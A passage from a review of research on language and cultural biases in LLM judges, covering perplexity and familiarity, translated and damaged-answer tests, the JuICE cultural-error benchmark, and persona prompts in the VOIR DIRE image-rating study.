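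Zhou and colleagues conclude that language bias is more than a preference for predictable text. That conclusion depends on perplexity being a good measure of familiarity, and a finding in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* suggests that it is a poor one across languages. Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, and models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. Suppose an English answer has a total surprise of 20 over 10 tokens, and its Yorùbá translation has 50 over 25. The Yorùbá text is much harder for the model, but both average 2 per token and so have the same perplexity. In the Cambridge data, the average per token was nearly the same across 23 languages, while the total for the same content varied by a factor of 2.6.

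The language term for Yorùbá may therefore include unfamiliarity that perplexity didn't measure. Zhou and colleagues warn that noise in their perplexity figures could make the language terms look too important, and they didn't check GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand. Their regression shows that perplexity per token can't account for the preference, but familiarity in a broader sense still might.

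Research on a related bias also points to familiarity as a partial explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied judges' preference for answers from models in their own family. These answers were more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2 against about 4 for other models' answers, and adjusting for this difference shrank the preference by 61%. The study doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference, because some other factor could make the answers both more predictable and better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own work within the most predictable quarter of outputs. This preference was clear on coding tasks but barely present on health questions.

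### English-heavy training as a cause

Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with the bias coming from training mainly on English, since the judges read English best and most of them favour it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a similar pattern in reward models. Two built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which were trained mainly on English text, were biased towards English. One built on Qwen3, a Chinese company's model, scored most consistently across languages when the prompt was in Chinese. Three models are too few to separate the effect of training language from the effects of their other differences.

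English may also influence a verdict when neither answer is in English. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare human-written texts with versions machine-translated into another language and back, using 200 items in each of 30 languages. GPT-4o favoured the machine-translated version most often in low-resource languages. The machine-translated texts that judges preferred tended to resemble English more closely in a model's internal representations and to be easier to predict from an English translation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from English-heavy training and later training on translated text, but they did not trace it to particular data.

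As a group, 12 LLMs showed no general preference for English in a study that tested question answering rather than judging. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) planted contradictory statements in collections of news articles and asked the models a question about them. For example, an English article might name one person as a band's original singer and a Chinese article another. The models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the conflict. They tended to ignore Russian, to favour Chinese in the longest collections, and to pick the statement in the language of the question.

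Chinese and Western models had similar preferences, although the Chinese ones leaned slightly against English. Russian did no better than Turkish, which has far less text online, so a model's preferences between languages needn't follow the languages' share of its training data. This result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because picking a fact from several articles is a different task from judging quality.

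None of these researchers varied the mix of languages in a model's training to test whether the bias changed. English-heavy training is still a plausible cause of the preference for English, but so are the quality of the training text in each language, the way models split words into tokens, and later training on human preferences.

### One comparison in English, Chinese and a mixture

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* introduced Judge-LS, a test that changes the language of a whole comparison while keeping its content the same. Its 419 comparisons come from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two answers objectively follows an instruction better. In most of them, the worse answer is deliberately tempting. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each comparison into Chinese and also wrote a version that mixes Chinese and English, as bilingual people often do. It was instructed to preserve every mistake, so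 if an answer listed four items when the instruction asked for three, the Chinese version had to list four too.

Four commercial judges saw each version in both orders and could declare a tie. Accuracy in this table gives half credit for ties, and the last two columns show how often the verdict differed from the English one:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in the mixture | Verdicts changed by Chinese | Verdicts changed by the mixture |
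|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Swapping the order of the two answers changed 12.1% of the verdicts in English on average, so translating a comparison into Chinese changed about as many verdicts as reordering it, but translation also made the judges less accurate. With ties counted as errors, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell by 6.2 points in Chinese, and 14.1% of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, so about 10% must have gone from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right.

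Mixing languages made the order of the answers matter more. The share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 12.1% in English to 18.1% with mixed languages, and from 10.3% to 22.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The judges also compared the better English answer with its own Chinese translation, where a tie is the right verdict. They declared ties in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose a winner, all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of cases and English in 2.6%.

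Differences between the two tests may explain why this result seems to contradict the English preference that Zhou and colleagues found. In the exam test, a judge had to pick one answer even when it couldn't distinguish the right one, so a slight lean towards English could decide the verdict. In Judge-LS, the judge could declare a tie. The two studies also tested different judges, and Chinese is one of the languages with the most text available. The Judge-LS result is good evidence that these four judges don't favour English over Chinese when the answers are equally good, but it isn't evidence about Swahili or Yorùbá.

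The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because no bilingual reader checked the translations, and GPT-4.1 Mini may have corrected or obscured some of the mistakes that made an answer worse. An automatic check flagged 19 comparisons whose length or numbers had changed suspiciously. Excluding them lowered the share of changed verdicts only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%, but the check can't detect subtle changes in meaning.

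### Damaged answers with a known verdict

Another way to know in advance which answer a judge should choose is to take a good answer and make it worse. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses a program to damage answers in five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, and padding the text with repeated sentences. The judge should always prefer the original. Because the program applies the same rules to every language, the method needs no translators or human raters.

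KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ten original answers in each of four languages. Each answer was damaged in five ways at two strengths and judged in two orders, giving 200 verdicts per language.

| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ties excluded | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 63% | 67% | 64% | 48% |
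| Padded answer preferred | 7.5% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Reliability score | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy and consistency, then subtracts for position bias. A further penalty for favouring padded answers applies only when a judge does so more than half the time, which never happened here. In Swahili, the judge's win rate for the original differed by 8 points between the two orders:

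reliability = (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.55

The gap between Hindi and Swahili is 16.4 points on a 100-point scale, a drop of 23%, though KC describes it as 23 points. The formula for the combined score uses weights chosen for KC, so the accuracy and consistency figures are more informative.

The judge's weakness in Swahili matches the exam results, but ten originals per language are too few for a precise estimate, and the difference between English and Hindi is too small to mean much. The originals also weren't translations of each other, so the Swahili ones may have been harder to judge. The same rule can also damage some answers more than others. The rule for deleting names relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and the rule for changing numbers has no effect on an answer that contains none.

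A simple program can catch the worst of these failures by checking that each damaged answer differs from its original. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows why such checks matter. In its experiment, the judge GLM-5.2 picked the truthful answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500.

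A software setting caused the gap. DeepSeek had written the false Turkish answers under a five-token limit, which cut them to about two words, and 12% were identical to the truthful answer. Ballı discovered this only by reading the items. With full-length answers, GLM-5.2 was right every time. Ballı then deliberately left 20 of 50 sentences unchanged in a test that damaged sentences by rule, and a simple text comparison found all 20. Such a comparison can't detect damage that is present but milder in one language than another.

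### Why English can win a comparison but not get the higher score

A judge can prefer English answers in direct comparisons and still give generous scores to answers in lower-resource languages when it sees one answer at a time. In the Cambridge study, Aya-Expanse-32B gave answers higher scores in Hindi than in English. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same model almost always preferred an English answer to one in another language, even when the question was in that other language.

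A possible explanation is that a judge scoring a single answer compares it with what it expects in that language. If it expects less of Hindi, a Hindi answer can score higher even though the judge finds it slightly worse. When the two answers appear together, the judge may hold both to one standard, and the lower expectation no longer helps the Hindi answer. Here is an invented example of one answer in two languages:

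| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Quality as the judge perceives it | 7 | 6 |
| Quality the judge expects in that language | 4 | 2.5 |
| Score when judged alone (the difference) | 3 | 3.5 |
| Result when judged together | Wins, 7 against 6 | Loses |

This account is consistent with the Cambridge researchers' idea that judges apply a looser standard where they are less certain, and with their finding that less predictable chat answers tended to score lower within a single language.

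Direct comparison also magnifies small differences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that judges' preference for long or authoritative answers affected pairwise verdicts more than it affected separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama and Qwen judges by making the losing answer in a pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering without improving it. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of verdicts derived from separate scores.

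In another test, where the two answers were equally good, the same judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Similarly, a slight preference for English could disappear when a judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, but decide the verdict when the judge must choose between two answers. Both studies used English text, so applying their results to language preference is an inference.

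Differences between the studies may also explain part of the conflict. The Cambridge researchers used chatbot replies, Zhou and colleagues used short exam answers, and the direction of the bias in single scores varies from study to study. Settling the question would require having one judge score the same answers individually and compare them directly. If the explanation above is right, a Hindi answer could pass a filter that rejects its English translation but lose to that translation in a direct comparison.

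## Comparing judges with local readers

A translation test can't reveal a cultural error that a judge misses in every language. In an example from *JuICE*, a story set in Indonesia describes the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but to an Indonesian reader it suggests funerals and ceremonies. A judge that misses this in both English and Indonesian can still give consistent scores. A program that shuffles sentences or changes numbers can't plant this kind of error either, so someone who knows the place has to find it.

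Translated tests also tend to leave out local subjects, because questions written for English speakers seldom mention them. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' exam scores with people's votes on chatbots. Scores on an exam written in Chinese correlated with the votes at 0.68, against 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of an English exam. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) argues that this comparison didn't control for the models' general strength. It also cites a 2025 study by Hupkes and Bogoychev, in which the gap between locally written and translated questions exceeded 20 percentage points for some models and languages. These studies tested models that answer questions, not judges, but translated tests of judges can also leave out local subjects.

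### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE*, released in May 2026, tests whether judges can find the errors that local readers find. It separates thin errors, which are surface mistakes or wrong facts, from thick errors, which readers can recognise only by interpreting the text. The idea comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" for accounts of what an action means to the people involved.

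The jasmine sentence contains a thick error. So does a story set in Bangladesh whose character goes to a coffee shop where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. These are the categories, with examples from the dataset:

| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | Calling soy milk *kacang kedelai*, which means soybeans |
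| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | Encouraging Korean students with the English phrase "Nailed It!" |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Making traditional snacks in a garden where every other activity is farming |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | Treating "religious activities" as another name for Islamic study |
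| Cultural connotation error | Thick | Presenting the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | Listing Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism |

The line between the types is not sharp. The error in the list of religions counts as thick because it is an omission, even though anyone could check the list against the six religions that Indonesia officially recognises.

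### How people and models marked the errors

Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B wrote the 1,050 responses in *JuICE*, which are stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The American responses are in English, and each of the other countries has one group in English and one in its main local language, which makes seven groups of 150. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected grammatical mistakes so that they wouldn't dominate the results.

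The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them read each response, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Each reader then checked the errors the other had found, and both checked the errors the models had found. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors in 33,621 sentences.

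Before the checks, Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 4.9 errors per response, GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, and the human readers marked 2.3. The human readers marked more errors than either model only in the American responses. In the checks, readers confirmed about 89% of the errors the models had marked, but only 76% of those other readers had marked.

The models may have had the higher rate because they found more clear-cut mistakes. Thick errors made up 46.5% of what people found, 39.1% of what Gemini found and 24.0% of what GPT found. But a fluent explanation may also persuade readers to accept an error they would never have noticed, and the study's design can't rule this out.

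Gemini 3.1 Pro then merged duplicates, tidied the explanations and sorted the errors into categories. On a sample of 191 errors, its categories agreed with a person's at a kappa of 0.56, close to the 0.59 between two people. Results for a single category are therefore less reliable than the overall results.

### How many errors the judges caught

The researchers gave ten judges the responses and asked them to mark the errors. They scored the judges on three measures:

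precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = errors found / all errors in the dataset

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a response has 10 errors and a judge flags 8 passages, 4 of them correctly. Its precision is 4/8 = 0.5, its recall is 4/10 = 0.4, and its F1 is 0.44. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a judge can't raise it much by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious mistake.

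A judge's flag counts as correct if the words it shares with a passage marked in the dataset make up more than a fifth of all the words in the two, counting shared words once. If a judge flags 5 words, the dataset marks 10, and 3 are in both, the overlap is 3/12, or 0.25, which is enough.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
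| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Even the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 45% of the errors, and more than half of its flags counted as false alarms. Its true precision is probably somewhat higher, because the dataset leaves out any error that one reader rejected, so flagging such a passage counts as a false alarm even if the other reader also found it wrong.

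The two highest scorers are closely related to the two models that helped build the dataset, which may have given them an advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash caught 48% of these, and no judge caught more. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46%.

The best F1 on the human-found errors was only 0.26, from Gemma 4 31B, but this score understates how well the judges did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 of 0.25 and recall of 0.46 imply a precision of about 0.17, far below its precision of 0.46 on the full dataset. Precision probably fell because a judge's flag on a real error counts as a false alarm here if only a model had found that error. Recall doesn't have this problem, so the 48% is the better guide.

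*JuICE* doesn't report how many of the errors found by one reader would also be found by a second reader working unaided. People may well miss many of them too, so this human baseline would make the judges' results easier to interpret.

### Which errors they missed

The six judges with the highest F1 were better at finding thin errors, with recall of 0.36 to 0.72 for explicit linguistic errors and 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies. Their recall was lower for connotation (0.25 to 0.55) and specificity (0.28 to 0.47), and lowest for missing context (0.19 to 0.31). The pattern was the same for human-found errors. Omissions may be especially hard to find in this format because a judge has to highlight words, and missing words can't be highlighted.

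The size of the gap depends on the judge. Across 14 models, including four built for particular regions, average recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones. Weaker judges missed many errors of both kinds, so most of the gap comes from stronger judges, which have become good at catching thin errors.

In a simpler version of the test, the judge saw one sentence with its full context and had to say whether the sentence contained an error. Recall was again lowest for missing context, at 0.10 to 0.31, so the difficulty isn't only in highlighting the right words. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of those with errors. By the published figures, about 82% of the sentences contain no error, so a judge that never reported one would be right almost as often.

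Fact-checking performed worse than every judge in the table, as measured by F1. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B extract cultural claims from the responses and check them against Wikipedia or Google Search results. Counting every unsupported claim as an error gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. In 2,122 sentences, the search results supported a claim even though the dataset marked an error in the passage. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but presented it as a feeling about funerals, although Koreans use the word much more broadly.

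### Differences between countries

The average F1 of the 14 models was lowest for American responses, at 0.21, and highest for Bengali responses about Bangladesh, at 0.42. This suggests that the judges don't simply apply American norms, since they should then do best on American responses.

This doesn't mean that the judges understand Bangladesh better than the United States. About 70% of the errors people found in the American responses were thick, compared with 36% in the Bengali ones, which contained many plain language mistakes. The Bengali responses also had 1,734 marked errors, compared with 661 in the American ones, so a judge's flag was more likely to match one. The researchers warn against using the scores to rank cultures. A fair comparison would need errors of the same type and difficulty in each country. *JuICE* is good evidence that judges miss errors that local readers notice,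 but not that they miss more of them outside the United States.

Comparing two languages within one country removes some of these differences. For Indonesia, the judges' recall was higher in English responses than in Indonesian ones, by 7 points for thick errors and 3 points for thin errors. Korea showed the same pattern. Judges may therefore notice cultural errors more easily in English, but the responses in the two languages are different texts, so their errors may not be equally hard to detect.

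None of the models built for a region did better in its own language than the strongest general models. On Korean responses, EXAONE 4.5 33B, a Korean model, had an F1 of 0.24. Gemma 4 31B, a general model of about the same size, had 0.40, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.48. On Indonesian responses, an Indonesian model with 9 billion parameters had 0.15, against 0.47 for GPT-5.5.

The local readers aren't a perfect reference either. Most came from universities, 80% of the Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older or rural readers might object to different things. Rater groups from different countries can also disagree about the same text.

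### Telling the judge what to look for

A judge might miss thick errors because nobody told it to look for them. The *JuICE* researchers tested this by adding definitions of the seven categories to Gemma 4 31B's prompt, or 16 example paragraphs, or both. Fourteen of the paragraphs contained errors and two did not. These are averages over four versions of each prompt:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
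|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to find errors | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| With examples from all categories | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| With definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| With definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

The fullest prompt raised F1 from 0.431 to 0.441. That gain is smaller than the variation between versions of the same prompt (standard deviation about 0.02). The balance between misses and false alarms changed more clearly. For every 100 errors in the dataset, the judge found four or five more and raised about 12 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile if a local editor reviews the flags, but probably not if a program acts on them.

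The guidance helped the judge catch errors it had been missing, raising recall by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 points for thin ones. The choice of examples also affected recall, which fell in four of the five thick categories when the examples showed only thin errors.

Guidance had a similar effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, in a single run of each prompt. On average, it raised their recall for thick cultural errors by 12 and 10 points, respectively. It also lowered their precision by about 4 points and their F1 slightly.

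The researchers conclude that a prompt can help a judge apply cultural knowledge the model already has, but can't supply knowledge it lacks. For example, defining "connotation error" in the prompt doesn't give the judge the meaning of jasmine in Indonesia. They suggest training the judge on culturally grounded data or letting it look things up in local sources.

A study of newer models supports this distinction. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) collected 71 quotations from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still use as jokes, chosen by a poll of fans. In one, a kindergarten director dressed as a wolf introduces himself with a rhymed threat. Models usually translated the line accurately but lost the joke because they dropped the rhyme.

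An LLM judge that read a whole film's translation did not track people's opinions of these passages, probably because a few decisive lines had little effect on its judgment among thousands of ordinary ones. An automatic evaluation did track people's opinions when it scored each quotation separately, using a reference translation and an explanation that a person had checked. The added text contained the missing knowledge, not just a description of the kind of error to look for.

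The same explanations helped the models that wrote the translations, especially GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. But even with web search, current models failed to find some of the quotations, and the explanations they wrote themselves helped less than the human-checked ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore think newer models are much better at using cultural knowledge than at supplying it.

### Errors planted in Korean answers

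In an earlier test, reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a human annotator inserted false information into answers that people had rated above 4 out of 5, by changing a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. The questions were mostly about Korean culture. The final set had 54 answers in which all three reviewers recognised the error.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded each answer and explained their grades. Each model mentioned the planted error in only 9 of the 54 answers. Of the 34 errors that changed a single word, GPT-4o caught one and Claude caught none. Of the seven that changed a paragraph, GPT-4o caught four and Claude caught six.

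The judges did better when they saw the original and the altered answer side by side. GPT-4o identified 26 errors and Claude 32. They also invented reasons for their choice in 13 and 16 cases, respectively. Two reward models preferred the altered answer more often than the original. In ordinary use, a judge rarely has a nearly identical correct answer to compare against, so the results for single answers are more realistic.

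When one ordinary Korean answer was clearly better than another, these same judges usually picked it (GPT-4o 88% of the time and Claude 89%). Across 20 models, skill at judging English answers predicted skill at judging Korean ones better than knowledge of Korean did. The general ability to recognise a good answer seems to carry over between languages, but the local knowledge needed to spot a false detail may not.

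Son and colleagues describe the planted errors as false information and cultural misrepresentations, but they don't report results for the two separately. They also didn't plant matching errors in English answers, where the judges might have missed small factual changes too. The test therefore shows that the judges were weak at checking facts in Korean, but it doesn't show whether culture was the cause. Both judges date from 2024, so the later results from *JuICE* are a better guide to recent models.

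### How often researchers check their judges

Few researchers who use a judge outside English have tested it this thoroughly. A team led by A. Seza Doğruöz searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, as it stood in November 2025 for *Challenges and Recommendations*. They found 650 papers that mentioned LLMs and judging in the title or summary. Only 49 of these also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and the team kept 33 after reading them.

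The 33 papers are about 5% of the 650, but this is only a rough measure of neglect. The team read only the 49 papers that matched its search terms, so it would have missed any that named a particular language without using one of those terms.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight didn't check it at all. Three of those eight used LLM judges on text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language skills. Another treated GPT-4o's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá. The third used three proprietary judges to score answers in Yorùbá.

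Comparing a judge with people in one language may give little evidence of how well it works in others. One of the 23 papers introduces a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese dialogues but compares it with people only in English. The survey recommends checking judges in every language on at least a small sample, and recording who the human raters are and how well they know the language.

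### Agreement with readers in India

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which has unusually detailed figures for cultural questions, tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture, instead of translating them from English. One Telugu question asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

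Three people rated every item. They worked for Karya, a company that employs many people from rural and marginalised communities. The judge was GPT-4-32K, a version of GPT-4. It compared answers in pairs and also scored single answers for language, quality and invented content. This table gives the average Fleiss' kappa:

| Questions | Pairs: between people | Pairs: people and judge | Single answers: between people | Single answers: people and judge |
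|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The judge agreed with people less on cultural questions. This could be partly because cultural questions are harder for anyone to judge, and in the pairwise test people also agreed less with each other. With single answers, however, agreement between people only fell from 0.49 to 0.47, while the judge's agreement with them fell from 0.37 to 0.24, a drop too large for human disagreement to explain.

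The result comes from one older judge and ten cultural questions per language, and those questions may differ from the health and finance ones in more than cultural content. But it has an advantage over *JuICE* because the same people and the same judge rated both kinds of question.

The judge also rated answers more generously than people did and was worse at detecting invented content. When people thought both answers in a pair contained inventions, the judge still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Agreement between the judge and people also varied by language. It was especially low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi in the pairwise test, and for Bengali and Odia when the judge rated single answers.

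The judge's rankings of the models were more reliable than its individual verdicts. Watts and colleagues found an average Kendall's tau of 0.76 between the judge's ranking and people's ranking when both compared pairs of answers, and 0.65 when both scored single answers. The figure was only 0.43 for single answers in Bengali.

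## Asking a judge to take a cultural point of view

Finding local raters for every culture is slow and expensive, so some researchers instead give the judge a persona prompt, such as "You are an American." This might work because the model's training text includes writing from many cultures. The model may have learned several sets of norms and apply one by default, in which case a prompt could make it apply another without further training.

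Asking a judge to take a cultural point of view is also cheap. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) reports paying about $3,000 for 1,860 ratings by people in 12 countries, or about $1.60 per rating. The 187,800 model ratings in *Jury Duty* cost about $1,700, or about one cent each.

Early results gave some support to the idea. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 answered the World Values Survey. Telling the model to act like a person from a particular country reduced but did not eliminate its lean towards dominant populations.

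A judge without a persona still reflects a particular viewpoint. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with several groups of human raters and found that, without a persona, the models generally matched White, college-educated raters best. A persona prompt at least makes the choice of viewpoint explicit.

### Images that divide American and Chinese raters

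The most direct test of cultural personas for judges is VOIR DIRE, a benchmark that *Jury Duty* introduced in June 2026. It has 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half mainland Chinese. Each image comes with a question of opinion, such as how appealing a meal looks.

Gemini 3 Pro Image generated all the images in matching pairs, for example an American and a Chinese version of a celebratory meal. The researchers kept the lighting and composition similar within each pair so that these wouldn't affect the ratings.

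Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored every image from 1 to 5. Raters mostly agreed within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two groups' scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. They differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food.

Such a gap can arise over convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality but people in mainland China see as a source of fresh, reliable meals. Both groups recognised which culture each image showed, so they disagreed about quality rather than what the images showed. A judge's measured agreement with people on these images therefore depends on which group the researchers ask.

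Six models served as judges: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each judge scored every image under ten prompts. Two had no persona, one in English and one in Chinese. The other eight combined an American or Chinese persona, a short or detailed description, and one of the two languages. The short description asked the judge to take the perspective of a typical American or Chinese person. The detailed description gave the persona an age between 24 and 30, like the human raters, and listed the social media it used.

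### Why the judges sided with the Chinese raters

On American images, the judges were slightly closer to the American raters. On Chinese images, they were much closer to the Chinese raters, and this was true even of the American models. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over all ten prompts:

| Images and judges | Error against American raters | Error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
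| American images, all judges | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese images, all judges | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| Chinese images, American judges | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Chinese images, Chinese judges | 1.92 | 0.88 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to two failures. One is that the judges are poorly calibrated and rarely give low scores. Scores of 1 and 2 made up only 6% to 16% of their ratings, depending on the judge. The American raters gave 213 images a score of 2 or less, but the judges scored those images that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

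A reluctance to give low scores can look like a cultural preference. Suppose a judge gives every image a 4:

| Invented image | American raters | Chinese raters | Judge | Error against American raters | Error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked only by the Chinese raters | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Liked only by the American raters | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

This judge ignores culture completely. It still seems to favour Chinese norms on the first image and American norms on the second, because its scores are always closer to those of the more generous group.

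The real judges behaved much like this. On average, the American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. The judges' averages for the two sets differed by only 0.16 points. The more generously the Chinese raters scored an image relative to the Americans, the more the judges leaned towards the Chinese raters (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.72).

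The other failure, one of orientation, is that the judges default to one group's reading. The researchers' evidence is that the judges still leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images after personas had brought back some of the missing low scores. But the personas brought back few of those scores, which weakens the argument. Even with the most effective American persona, the judges gave a 1 or 2 in only 22% to 27% of the cases where the American raters had. The low scores still missing could explain the remaining lean.

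The correlations are better evidence for a separate orientation failure. Every judge's ratings correlated more closely with the Chinese raters' than with the Americans', and correlation doesn't depend on whether scores are high or low overall. But a judge that avoids low scores also gives similar scores to images that Americans disliked to different degrees, which can weaken its correlation with American ratings. An orientation failure is therefore plausible but hard to separate from the calibration failure, which is well established.

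The researchers warn that their choice of images affects which culture the judges appear to lean toward. They looked for images that Chinese and American raters would score differently and dropped those that didn't divide the two groups, such as a cup of instant noodles that both rated fairly well. Chinese raters usually scored the remaining images higher than Americans did. The same judges could appear to lean American on a set of images that Americans enjoyed and Chinese raters disliked.

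VOIR DIRE is evidence against the idea that judges apply American norms everywhere, though it doesn't show that they prefer Chinese norms in general. A judge with American standards would have given many of the Chinese images low scores, as the American raters did, but none of the six judges did so consistently.

The lean also appeared, though smaller, on 60 real photographs, so it wasn't an artefact of generated images either. On photographs of Chinese subjects, the judges were 0.18 points closer to the Chinese raters than to the American ones, compared with 0.44 points on generated images of the same subjects.

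LLM judges can also be too generous by the standards of the culture a text describes. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, five LLM judges scored stories about the Xichangana community in Mozambique, using a general scoring guide and no persona. They typically scored the stories between 60 and 69 out of 100, while community members gave an average of 24.5. Members objected, for example, to Portuguese that sounded Brazilian and to a character wearing a hat in a hospital, which they considered disrespectful.

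In the same study, judges also erred in the other direction. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored stories about the Kikuyu community in Kenya 14 to 16 points lower than its members did. Telling every judge to be stricter would widen that gap.

### What the personas changed

The judges in VOIR DIRE did respond to personas. Their average error against raters from the culture in the image was 0.81 points when the persona matched that culture and 1.09 when it didn't.

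This comparison shows that the wrong persona does harm, but not that the right one is better than none. The published averages suggest that it isn't. Over all ten prompts, the error against raters from the image's own culture was about 0.91, the average of 0.87 for American images and 0.94 for Chinese ones. Four prompts had a matching persona, four had a mismatched one and two had none. If every prompt counts equally, the error without a persona must have been about 0.73:

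0.4 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 1.09 + 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.91

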